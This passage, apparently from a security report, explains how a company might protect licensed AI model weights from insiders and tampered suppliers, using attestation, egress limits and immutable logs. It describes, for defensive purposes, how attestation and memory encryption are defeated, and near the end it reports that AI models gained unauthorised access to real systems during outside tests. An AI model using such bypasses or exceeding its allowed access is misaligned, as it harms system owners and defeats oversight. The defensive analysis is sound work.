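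Google allows some exceptions. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, which alerts both the central security team and the service's owners. Another process checks at least once a day for running programs that don't meet current policy, but it only notifies their owners and doesn't stop the programs. Google also reviews outside developers' code less thoroughly than its own. It uses other controls, which the document doesn't describe, for some work that doesn't suit review before every run, including repeated machine-learning experiments. That exception could matter a great deal at an AI laboratory, where such experiments often need access to weights.

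Norbury would have to add a check of this kind itself. Kubernetes, the widely used open-source system for running containers, will by default run any container it is pointed to, as the payments company Block notes in Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, which describes the check that Block built. Google also sells a version to its cloud customers. In that product, a person or an automated build signs the container's hash, and the cloud service verifies the signature before starting the container. (Google calls the signed statement an attestation, but it doesn't involve special hardware.)

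The settings determine how much protection this gives. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describes a trial mode that records violations but lets the containers run, and a list of exempt containers that always run. If a customer exempts a container by its tag, anyone who can move the tag can choose what runs. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google began in trial mode and found that its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start.

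The container's hash also doesn't cover anything the program loads after it starts. Norbury's 2 terabytes of weights would probably be in separate storage, so an operator could replace them without changing the container. Norbury could put the expected hash of the weights in the reviewed configuration and have a small program of its own check the weights against it before Tarn's server loads them. Tarn's server shouldn't do this check itself, because a tampered version could skip it.

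A compromised version of Tarn's server would pass the admission check if Norbury's staff had approved it. An operator with full control of a machine could also avoid the check by starting a program there without going through Kubernetes. In Google's design, such a program would lack the certificate it needs to get data from other services, unless the operator copied one from a legitimate program running on the same machine.

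## Hardware attestation against the operator

An operator with full control of a machine can start unapproved programs and also read the memory of any running program, including the unencrypted weights inside Tarn's server. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to stop the operator from reading that memory. The processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that the operating system never receives, so an administrator who copies that part gets only encrypted data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

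The main technologies for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. Intel's older SGX protects only part of a program, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop it in favour of TDX. Protecting a whole virtual machine is convenient because existing software needs few changes, but it puts more software inside the enclave, and a flaw in any of that software could expose the weights.

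### How the weights' key reaches the machine

Encrypted memory is little use if the operator can choose which program runs inside it. Attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a machine has loaded, deals with this. Suppose the laboratory that licenses the model to Norbury wants to keep the weights from Norbury's staff. Based on the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the process would go like this:

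1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and sends Norbury the encrypted file. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, which releases keys only under set conditions.
2. Norbury's machine starts a protected virtual machine that contains Tarn's inference server.
3. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
4. The virtual machine creates a new key pair. The hardware puts the public key and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
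5. The key service checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a list of approved ones.
6. If the measurement is there, the service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

An administrator who altered Tarn's server before step 2 would change the measurement, and the key service would refuse. An administrator who intercepted the message in step 6 couldn't read it, because the private key never leaves the virtual machine. The key service also has to reject any enclave running in debug mode, because that mode lets people inspect the enclave's memory.

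The laboratory gets a record of every key release, and it can keep the service offline except when a machine needs to load the model. Norbury's administrators can still switch the machine off or cut its network connection, so none of this protects against outages.

### Graphics processors

Most of a large model's arithmetic happens on GPUs, which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to include them:

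- The GPU has its own enclave and receives the key directly. The main processor only passes on data it can't read.
- Both have enclaves. The main processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU.
- The GPU has no enclave, and the system reserves it for the main processor's enclave. The paper calls this "not airtight", because data travels between the two unencrypted.

NVIDIA's recent GPUs work in the second way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. Whoever checks the system receives one report from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and another from the GPU.

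Norbury's 2 terabytes don't fit on a single GPU, so its security also depends on the connections between GPUs. On one recent NVIDIA system, a program called Fabric Manager sets up these connections from the host machine, outside the enclave. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that a customer can confirm that the GPUs are in protected mode but can't yet get signed evidence about Fabric Manager, its settings or the routes it has programmed, and so has to take these on trust. Encryption should limit what an operator could learn by changing the routes.

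### What four designs hide, and from whom

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Who approves the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | Apple's staff, and Google's where Apple uses Google's machines | Apple, which publishes every release |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users' requests | Everyone except the user, including Google | Google |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Weights, customers' text or both | The cloud company, and the model's owner and its customers from each other | All parties can audit the code; the model's owner sets the conditions for the key |
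| NVIDIA's reference design | Weights and customers' data | Weights from the customer and whoever runs the machines; data from the model's owner | The model's owner |

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute system in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any tool that would let its engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. This is stricter than Google's Borg, where an engineer can override the admission check in an emergency. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to machines that attest to running publicly listed software. To run a modified version, a rogue employee would therefore have to publish it in Apple's transparency log first. Researchers can download each release and run it on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud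 Compute*.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports. Apple also makes the chips, writes the software and runs the machines. Its design can stop a single employee, but it offers less protection to a user who distrusts the whole company.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that for any component that could leak users' data, the software evidence must come from hardware made by at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker could not defeat the check alone. Apple also treats the software outside the enclave as part of what users must trust, and promises to publish all of it. The company planned to phase in the full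 protections during a preview that summer.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, uses AMD enclaves for ordinary processing. The models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), on a platform that Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Like Apple, Google both makes these chips and operates the system, so outside reviews matter more. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which studied selected aspects of the system, according to its *Public Report* (2025). InfoQ (2025) lists a review of the overall design, an assessment of the software that encrypts connections, and an analysis of the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Particle News reports that NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay and attestation flaws that could let an attacker interrupt the service. Google was working on fixes.

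The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper sets out design principles and doesn't describe what Anthropic runs. It recommends that the program in the enclave be a general loader with no secrets of its own, so that everyone can inspect it. The loader can load different models without changing, so the approved list needs few updates.

NVIDIA's design fits Norbury best because it covers a proprietary model running on a customer's machines. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner decides which measurements are acceptable, and a separate key-release authority applies that decision. The people who run the machines never receive readable weights. Norbury could adopt this design and still have staff install, monitor and repair its servers.

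All four designs assume that nobody can forge the chip's report, that the operator can't tamper with the hardware, that the measured software is harmless, and that the approved list can be trusted.

### Forged reports

Attestation fails if an attacker obtains the secret behind the chip's signature. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted this secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors using only software. They could then sign a report listing any firmware version, including the newest.

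AMD said it didn't think any action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that earlier attack as impossible on firmware released since 2021. AMD's answer is weak against a compromised operator, who can choose which firmware the machine loads. The operator could install an old version, extract the secret and sign reports that falsely show the latest update. The laboratory's safest response would be to refuse that generation of processors.

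An operator may not need the secret if they can corrupt the processor's protections before it signs a report. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host interferes with how an AMD chip routes data at startup. The chip then reports that protection is active when it isn't. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host can then read the protected memory and forge reports, and the attack worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates. Later that year, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same part of the chip, with similar results.

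AMD rated the severity of Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. StackWarp, a flaw that lets a malicious host run code inside a protected virtual machine, was rated 4.6, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The scoring system lowers the score of any attack that requires administrator privileges. This is sensible for most software, but confidential computing is meant to protect against administrators, so a company that relies on it should treat such flaws as more serious than their scores indicate.

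Firmware updates help only if the key service requires them. Reports normally include the firmware version, so the laboratory can set a minimum and raise it after each fix. Norbury's machines could not then load the model until its staff updated them.

The chip maker is also a risk. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access if a government compelled it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the Intel service that checks its attestation evidence as independent, but if the virtual machine also runs on an Intel processor, Intel both certifies and checks the evidence.

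### Physical access

Three recent attacks involved placing a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Reached protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Took signing keys from fully updated Intel machines |
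| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Forged reports on Intel TDX, with more limited effects on AMD |

The prices matter because people had defended these systems by arguing that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who developed TEE.fail, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They built their own device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

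The access needed is also modest. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, warns that data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. For DDRop, the attacker needs software control of the server and a brief visit to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier devices for this type of memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed it down.

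All three exploit trade-offs that chip makers accepted in order to encrypt large amounts of memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The encryption also doesn't verify that data is current, so the processor may accept an old value as a new one. Chuang and colleagues note that an earlier version of SGX had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The newer design was meant to protect a terabyte.

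TEE.fail is especially relevant to AI because its attack didn't require breaking into a GPU. The researchers used a stolen Intel key to forge the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. Their software passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. A key service that accepted such evidence would send the attacker the key to the model weights.

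Neither Intel nor AMD regards these attacks as failures of its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. In its reply to Battering RAM, Intel mentioned an optional integrity feature that gives some extra protection, and advised anyone relying on its chips to check how well the machines are physically protected. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, and a simple software patch can't fix it.

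The vendors are consistent, but the exclusion leaves customers in an odd position. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, notes that the company that owns a cloud machine usually also runs its software. Under this design, customers trust that company with the hardware but not with the software. Norbury, which runs its own servers, is in the same position with respect to the laboratory as that company is to its customers.

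### Checking which machine answers

If the key service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, attack it at home and use a forged report to request the key to the weights, however well Norbury guards its own building. The laboratory can prevent this by accepting reports only from particular chips.

Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. If the service accepts 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it accepts only Norbury's 40, the chance is about 0.4%.

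*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to check that an attestation report comes from a machine the organisation owns, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier, and the key service compares that identifier with the one in the report. A report from an attacker's server would carry the wrong identifier. The attacker couldn't change it even with a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and Apple's ledger records every Google machine in its fleet.

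Identifying the machine could also help with a weakness in attested connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

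Lists of chips don't protect against someone who can open the right machine. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. At Norbury, those attackers would include any compromised operator who can enter the server room alone. On rented machines, they would include the cloud staff whom Habryka and Karnofsky argued about. The 2025 and 2026 attacks support Habryka's point about physical access but don't show that anyone has used it to steal a model, so attestation doesn't settle that dispute.

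### A tampered server with a valid report

Suppose every chip is sound and nobody can enter the server room, but an attacker has altered version 8 of Tarn's server software. The laboratory receives the release with a valid signature, tests it and adds its measurement to the approved list. Norbury's processor then correctly reports that the machine is running version 8. The key service sends the key, and the malicious program receives the weights.

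Attestation establishes which binary is running, so it works as designed when that binary is the one the laboratory approved, even if the binary is flawed or malicious. NVIDIA therefore says its design does not protect against malicious virtual-machine images, flaws in the inference code, or applications that log customers' text.

Confidential computing can even make the tampering harder to find. Enclaves disable debugging and monitoring tools because an operator could use them to steal data, but engineers also use those tools to investigate suspicious behaviour. Norbury's staff could see encrypted traffic leaving the machine but could not inspect the program that sent it.

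Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the system that builds the enclave's software an "extremely fruitful target". They recommend letting every party read the source code and repeat the build, and including as little third-party software as possible. Reproducible builds are particularly useful because anyone who repeats the build can also calculate the measurement that the processor should report. Since Tarn's source code is closed, the laboratory would need Tarn's cooperation to do this.

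Apple's design limits the damage from a flaw in the inference software. On Google's machines, the design replaces that software after a short time and keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that outside data can't reach. These measures would help against an attacker who breaks into an honest program, but a program that was malicious from the start would still be malicious after every restart.

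Like a container's hash, the measurement doesn't cover what the program fetches after it starts. Microsoft recommends treating permission to use sensitive data as a lease that expires unless the machine supplies fresh evidence. This limits how long a changed machine can keep receiving keys, but a program that has already copied the weights elsewhere doesn't need another key.

### Control of the approved list

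Anyone who can add a measurement to the approved list can write a program that prints the weights' decryption key and get it through hardware attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly point out that anyone who can edit the key service's access rules can decrypt the weights, as can anyone who takes over that person's account.

The location of the key service determines who has this power.

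| Location | Who could misuse it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that runs the model | The cloud company, or anyone with the model owner's administrator account | One edit to the rules can release the weights |
| A machine belonging to the model's owner | The owner's administrators | The owner has to build and secure the service |
| Inside an enclave | Whoever controls that enclave's software | It is difficult to build, especially without permanent storage |

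The last option prevents administrators from accessing the key, and the think tank RAND effectively requires it for models that need protection against the most capable states. But it relies on a program in another enclave, and someone has to approve that program too.

Old entries are as dangerous as false ones because they allow a rollback attack. An operator could start the flawed version 7 of Tarn's server, exploit it from outside and take the weights. The laboratory therefore has to remove version 7 from the list promptly, even if some of Norbury's machines still depend on it.

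### How Norbury's trusted set changes

| Party | Without confidential computing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Norbury's fifty authorised people | Any one can copy the weights | They can stop the service, but can't copy the weights unless they can tamper with the hardware |
| Tarn | A tampered server can steal the weights | The same |
| People who control the approved list | No such role | They can release the weights |
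| Chip makers | They could hide a flaw in the hardware | They could also certify false reports |

A rough calculation shows how large the shift could be. Suppose again that each person has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, and that there is a 2% chance that Tarn delivers a tampered server which passes every check. Leave out attacks on the hardware. If any of the fifty can copy the weights, the yearly risk of theft is:

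1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 40.7%

Now suppose that five people at the laboratory control the approved list, and any two of them must agree to a change. The chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.1%, and the total becomes:

1 − 0.999 × 0.98 ≈ 2.1%

The risk falls by about 95%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from Tarn's server. Under these assumptions, the laboratory would gain much more from a second, independent build of that server than from a third approver for the list. If one person could change the list alone, the total risk would be about 6.8%, and the list would contribute more to it than the server.

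The calculation covers only theft of the weights. Norbury's product staff could still rewrite the system prompt if the server reads it from an ordinary file. Including the prompt in the measured software would stop them, but every edit would then need a new approval, as it would if the prompt were signed.

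## When both are compromised

The 2.1% figure assumes that a tampered server, which can read the weights, can always send them out of Norbury's network, but a firewall might stop it. With attestation in place, a compromised operator can't read the weights but can open a route through the firewall, so an attacker who controls both the operator and the server can steal the model.

### How one compromise leads to the other

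An attacker doesn't have to compromise an operator and a supplier separately. A tampered tool can steal an operator's login tokens, which is a risk for anyone who installed the altered OVHcloud files. An attacker can also use a token stolen from a supplier to publish a tampered release, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026 after the company leaked a master key.

The cycle can repeat. In March 2026 it apparently ran from Trivy to LiteLLM and then to LiteLLM's users, and any of those users that publish software could have passed it on. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), issued jointly with other American agencies and agencies from four allied countries, warns that advanced attackers often combine several methods, which gets them through layered defences more effectively.

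This overlap can cancel most of the benefit of a second barrier. Suppose five people at Norbury can change the firewall, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and the chance of a tampered server is 2%. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 4.9%, and the chance that the server is also tampered with is 4.9% × 2%, or about 0.1%. But if the attacker who tampers with Tarn's server can always reach one of the five too, for instance through a Tarn tool on their laptops, the chance of both is 2%, and the firewall adds no protection.

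### What each defence still protects

In the table below, the compromised operator is one of Norbury's fifty operators and has no access to the server room. The compromised binary is a version of Tarn's server that an attacker altered during the build, before Tarn signed it. In the last column, one attacker controls both.

| Defence | Compromised operator | Compromised binary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
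| Signature check | Exposes a swapped file, unless the operator can change the check | Nothing, because Tarn signed the file | Nothing |
| Independent rebuild | Exposes a file that doesn't match Tarn's source | Exposes the tampering | Exposes the tampering, if someone outside Norbury compares the hashes and can block the release |
| Two-party approval | Protects the weights and prompt, unless a colleague consents carelessly | Nothing, because the server already handles both | The operator still needs consent to edit the prompt, but the server can change the answers anyway |
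| Admission check | Stops unapproved programs and settings | Nothing, once staff have approved the release | Stops other unapproved programs |
| Attestation | Hides the weights and customers' text from the operator | Nothing, because the server is the approved program | Nothing against this attacker |
| Egress limit | Slows theft of the weights, if the operator can't raise the limit | Slows theft of the weights | Slows theft, if someone else controls the limit |
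| Separate logs | Preserve a record of the operator's actions | Record the server's traffic, but not what it does in memory | Preserve both records |

Signatures, admission checks and attestation fail in the last column because they can establish only that the approved program is running, and that program is itself compromised. The rebuild, the egress limit and the logs can still help because they can be kept outside the control of both the operator and the server. If the operator's account can change the limit or delete the logs, those controls fail too.

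RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, argues that spending more to stop one type of attack, such as unauthorised code, doesn't make up for weak defences against another, such as bribery, because an attacker can take the easier route.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. Norbury's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, so copying them would take:

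- At 10 megabytes a second: 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days
- At 1 megabyte a second: 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that an attacker will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models rounded that far still perform decently. Norbury's weights have 16 bits each, so a 4-bit copy would fill 500 gigabytes. Some models divide their work among specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

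| What leaves the network | Size | At 10 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 23 days | 571 years |
| The weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 GB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 36 years |
| A customer's 2,000-character message | 2 KB | 0.0002 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 18 seconds |
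| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.000003 seconds | 0.00003 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

RAND gives a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour as an example for a server on which authorised staff can run any code. That limit would be far too strict for Norbury's public service. It allows only 111 bytes a second, while a single answer at 50 tokens a second, with about four bytes per token, uses 200 bytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would allow about 5,000 simultaneous answers, ignoring network overhead, but a thief could then take the 4-bit weights in less than a week.

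Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the figures, a strict limit is feasible for a research machine that returns a few numbers but not for a server with thousands of customers.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic that has to leave, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from an answer before sending it. They acknowledge that the approach assumes the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. A server that has been tampered with could also hide pieces of the weights in answers to the attacker's own account. Those answers would still count towards the limit, but they would look like ordinary traffic.

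A limit on transfer speed mainly gives defenders time, so they have to notice the theft before it finishes. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's agent system on October 10 published the malicious release 11 days later. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy 950 gigabytes in that time, nearly twice the size of the 4-bit weights.

Limits on individual accounts give less protection if one attacker can reach many accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, fifty accounts. One compromised researcher would need more than ten years to take 125 gigabytes, but an attacker with a tampered tool on all fifty laptops would need two and a half months. Together the fifty quotas allow 600 gigabytes a year, but RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for Norbury. Norbury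 would therefore need a cap on the whole server as well as on each account.

The limit itself also needs protection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists limits on data leaving its sensitive networks, but doesn't publish the rates or say who can change them.

### Keys, messages and behaviour

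Even the strictest limit in the table lets a key out in less than a second. The key to the weights is especially valuable because Norbury stores the encrypted weights outside the enclave, and probably keeps backups. An attacker could slowly copy the encrypted file from a badly protected backup, and the tampered server would then need to send out only the 32-byte key. Norbury should therefore apply the egress limit to every copy of the weights, including encrypted ones. Anthropic uses a related control that prevents its systems from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

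A limit on outbound traffic also can't protect customers' messages, because they are too small. An attacker interested in one lawyer or politician could take years of that person's conversations without noticeably increasing traffic.

Altered behaviour needs no extra traffic, because a slanted answer is about as long as an honest one and leaves by the same route. So Norbury has to find such changes by checking the answers.

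The laboratory's research methods are also at risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on certain methods in a brief conversation or learn them by glancing at a screen. No network control would prevent such a leak, which might save a competitor much of the work of developing its own model.

### Limiting access and outbound traffic

Reducing standing access limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. It protects less against malware on an engineer's laptop, because the malware can wait until a colleague approves a genuine request and then use the open session. The NSA guidance recommends dedicated computers for administrative work. If Norbury's engineers used them, malware in a chat app or a programming tool on an everyday laptop could not reach the session. A tampered administration tool still could, because the engineers would have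 to install it on the dedicated computer.

If a company blocks outbound traffic by default, its servers can contact only approved destinations. This might have stopped much of the harm from the October version of LiteLLM on those servers, because the malware had to contact outside computers to deliver stolen data and fetch new code. Developers' laptops are harder to restrict because people use them to browse the web.

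If the approved list includes a site where anyone can open an account and upload files, such as GitHub, malware can send the data there. Norbury's inference server also has to answer customers, so an attacker can become a customer and receive the data in the server's responses.

Changes to the list should need approval from someone outside the team that runs the servers. Otherwise an attacker with a tampered server needs to compromise only one of its usual administrators to open a route.

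### Keeping logs out of reach

If LiteLLM had immediately copied its release records to a system that the hijacked accounts couldn't edit, investigators would still have had them after the October attacker deleted the originals. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit starting at the second of its five security levels, and hardware protection for those logs starting at the fourth. The NSA guidance also recommends storing logs where nobody can change them.

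At Norbury, the servers could send each log entry to a system run by a different team or company, where Norbury's administrators could add entries but not change or delete them. Alerts should also go to someone outside the administrators' team, since a compromised operator might dismiss a warning about their own actions.

A tampered server can write false entries to protected storage, such as recording that it sent 300 gigabytes of answers in a month when it sent 800. Norbury could catch this by having its network equipment count the traffic independently. Using different suppliers for the equipment and the server would be safer still, because one tampered update couldn't then falsify both counts.

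Extra logs also give attackers another place to steal customers' text from. The outside system needs only accounts, times, actions and amounts of data for this purpose, so Norbury can leave conversations out of the logs.

### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier improves security only if an attacker has to defeat both. If each of two products has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, then:

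- If the attacker needs both: 0.02² = 0.04%
- If either one is enough: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%

Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to connections between sites. All traffic has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If one supplier's device has a backdoor, the other still encrypts the data. The connection is less reliable, however, because it fails if any device does.

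The draft defines different suppliers as different companies. That definition allows two products that use the same cryptographic library, and a flaw in that library could affect both.

Norbury can't use two inference servers in the same way, since each needs the whole model unencrypted. If it sent half its customers to Tarn's server and half to a competitor's, either could steal the weights, roughly doubling the risk of theft. But a second server could recalculate a sample of Tarn's answers and reveal a tampered sampler. Norbury could do this with little extra risk of theft by putting the second server on an isolated network and letting out only a "match" or "no match" for each answer. At one bit each, a thousand results an hour would come to 125 bytes, so this server could have a much stricter egress limit than the public one.

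### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security levels that many AI companies and researchers now use. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then described the protection a company would need against five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds on insiders | What it adds on suppliers |
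|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Check the reputation of important software |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | More training, but insiders are not part of the threat | Review each supplier's security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An insider-threat programme, and no direct reading of the weights | Keep an inventory of software, and require security that matches the company's own |
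| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees | Require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone | Use only software and hardware from inside the company or from extremely reliable sources |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, even though that level doesn't cover them. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, which leaves out part of what SL3 is meant to cover.

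RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. This is the part of the scheme most relevant to an attacker who controls both an operator and a binary. If that attacker can switch off three of four layers with one administrator's account, the company has at most two independent layers.

### What other standards ask

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, sets out detailed controls for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

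To address insider threats, the draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level have new background checks every 18 months, and those at the highest have them every 13. Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the highest level. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected rooms at all times.

The draft requires continuous assessment of suppliers, background checks on key developers, and contracts that extend the same rules to subcontractors. The company must also test a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery. Only tested and signed code may run on the machines that hold the weights. These requirements would make it harder to run a tampered binary on those machines, though an attacker inside a supplier's build system could still get one signed.

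The draft, RAND's levels and the NSA guidance are all recommendations. The NSA guidance fits Norbury best because it is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It recommends two-person control of the weights, keys stored in dedicated hardware, and checks on the origin and integrity of each file. If a supplier can't meet the organisation's standards, the guidance allows the organisation to accept the risk knowingly. Norbury might have to do this with Tarn's closed-source server.

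Separate guidance from the NSA and its allies covers AI suppliers in more detail. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to track its origin with hashes and signatures.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which describes one way to meet some of those duties. On the Future of Life Institute's website, they call the code a voluntary tool. A company can therefore decline to follow the code but must still comply with the Act.

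The code gives companies considerable freedom over security. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, explains that the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal" and include protecting against insiders and securing unreleased weights. Norbury licenses its model, so these duties would presumably fall mainly on the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's own statement, but OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under a California law and the European code. It lists approval by several people, detailed logs and encryption for unreleased weights. Against insider threats, it lists screening and training of employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and restrictions on outbound traffic.

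OpenAI's list of security measures has no separate entry on suppliers. This is surprising because the document dates from the same spring that attacks on Axios and TanStack led OpenAI to replace its signing certificates twice. OpenAI describes the list as incomplete, and its responses to those attacks show that it has controls on packages. Still, the framework describes much more about how OpenAI guards against its staff than how it guards against its software suppliers.

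Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for AI that could fully automate research in fields such as AI itself. Anthropic explicitly does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because it fears that a developer that slowed down alone would leave the field to less careful competitors.

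### Anthropic's hardening work

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what it takes to improve security quickly. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says it did this because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly.

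Besides reducing standing access, the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired old configurations and shared services, and tightened the isolation around its workloads. It also expanded monitoring of individual machines.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers worked on this full-time for three months, they alone contributed about 38 person-years.

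Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts lost standing access or how many exceptions remain, so outsiders can't measure the improvement. But the work shows that a large AI company can make such changes within a few months if it is willing to delay products.

The work did not cover tests that other organisations ran on Anthropic's models. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during these tests. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. Blocking outbound traffic on Anthropic's own clusters could not have prevented this. Norbury would have the same problem if it gave a contractor a copy of its system to test on the contractor's machines.

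### How much to build now

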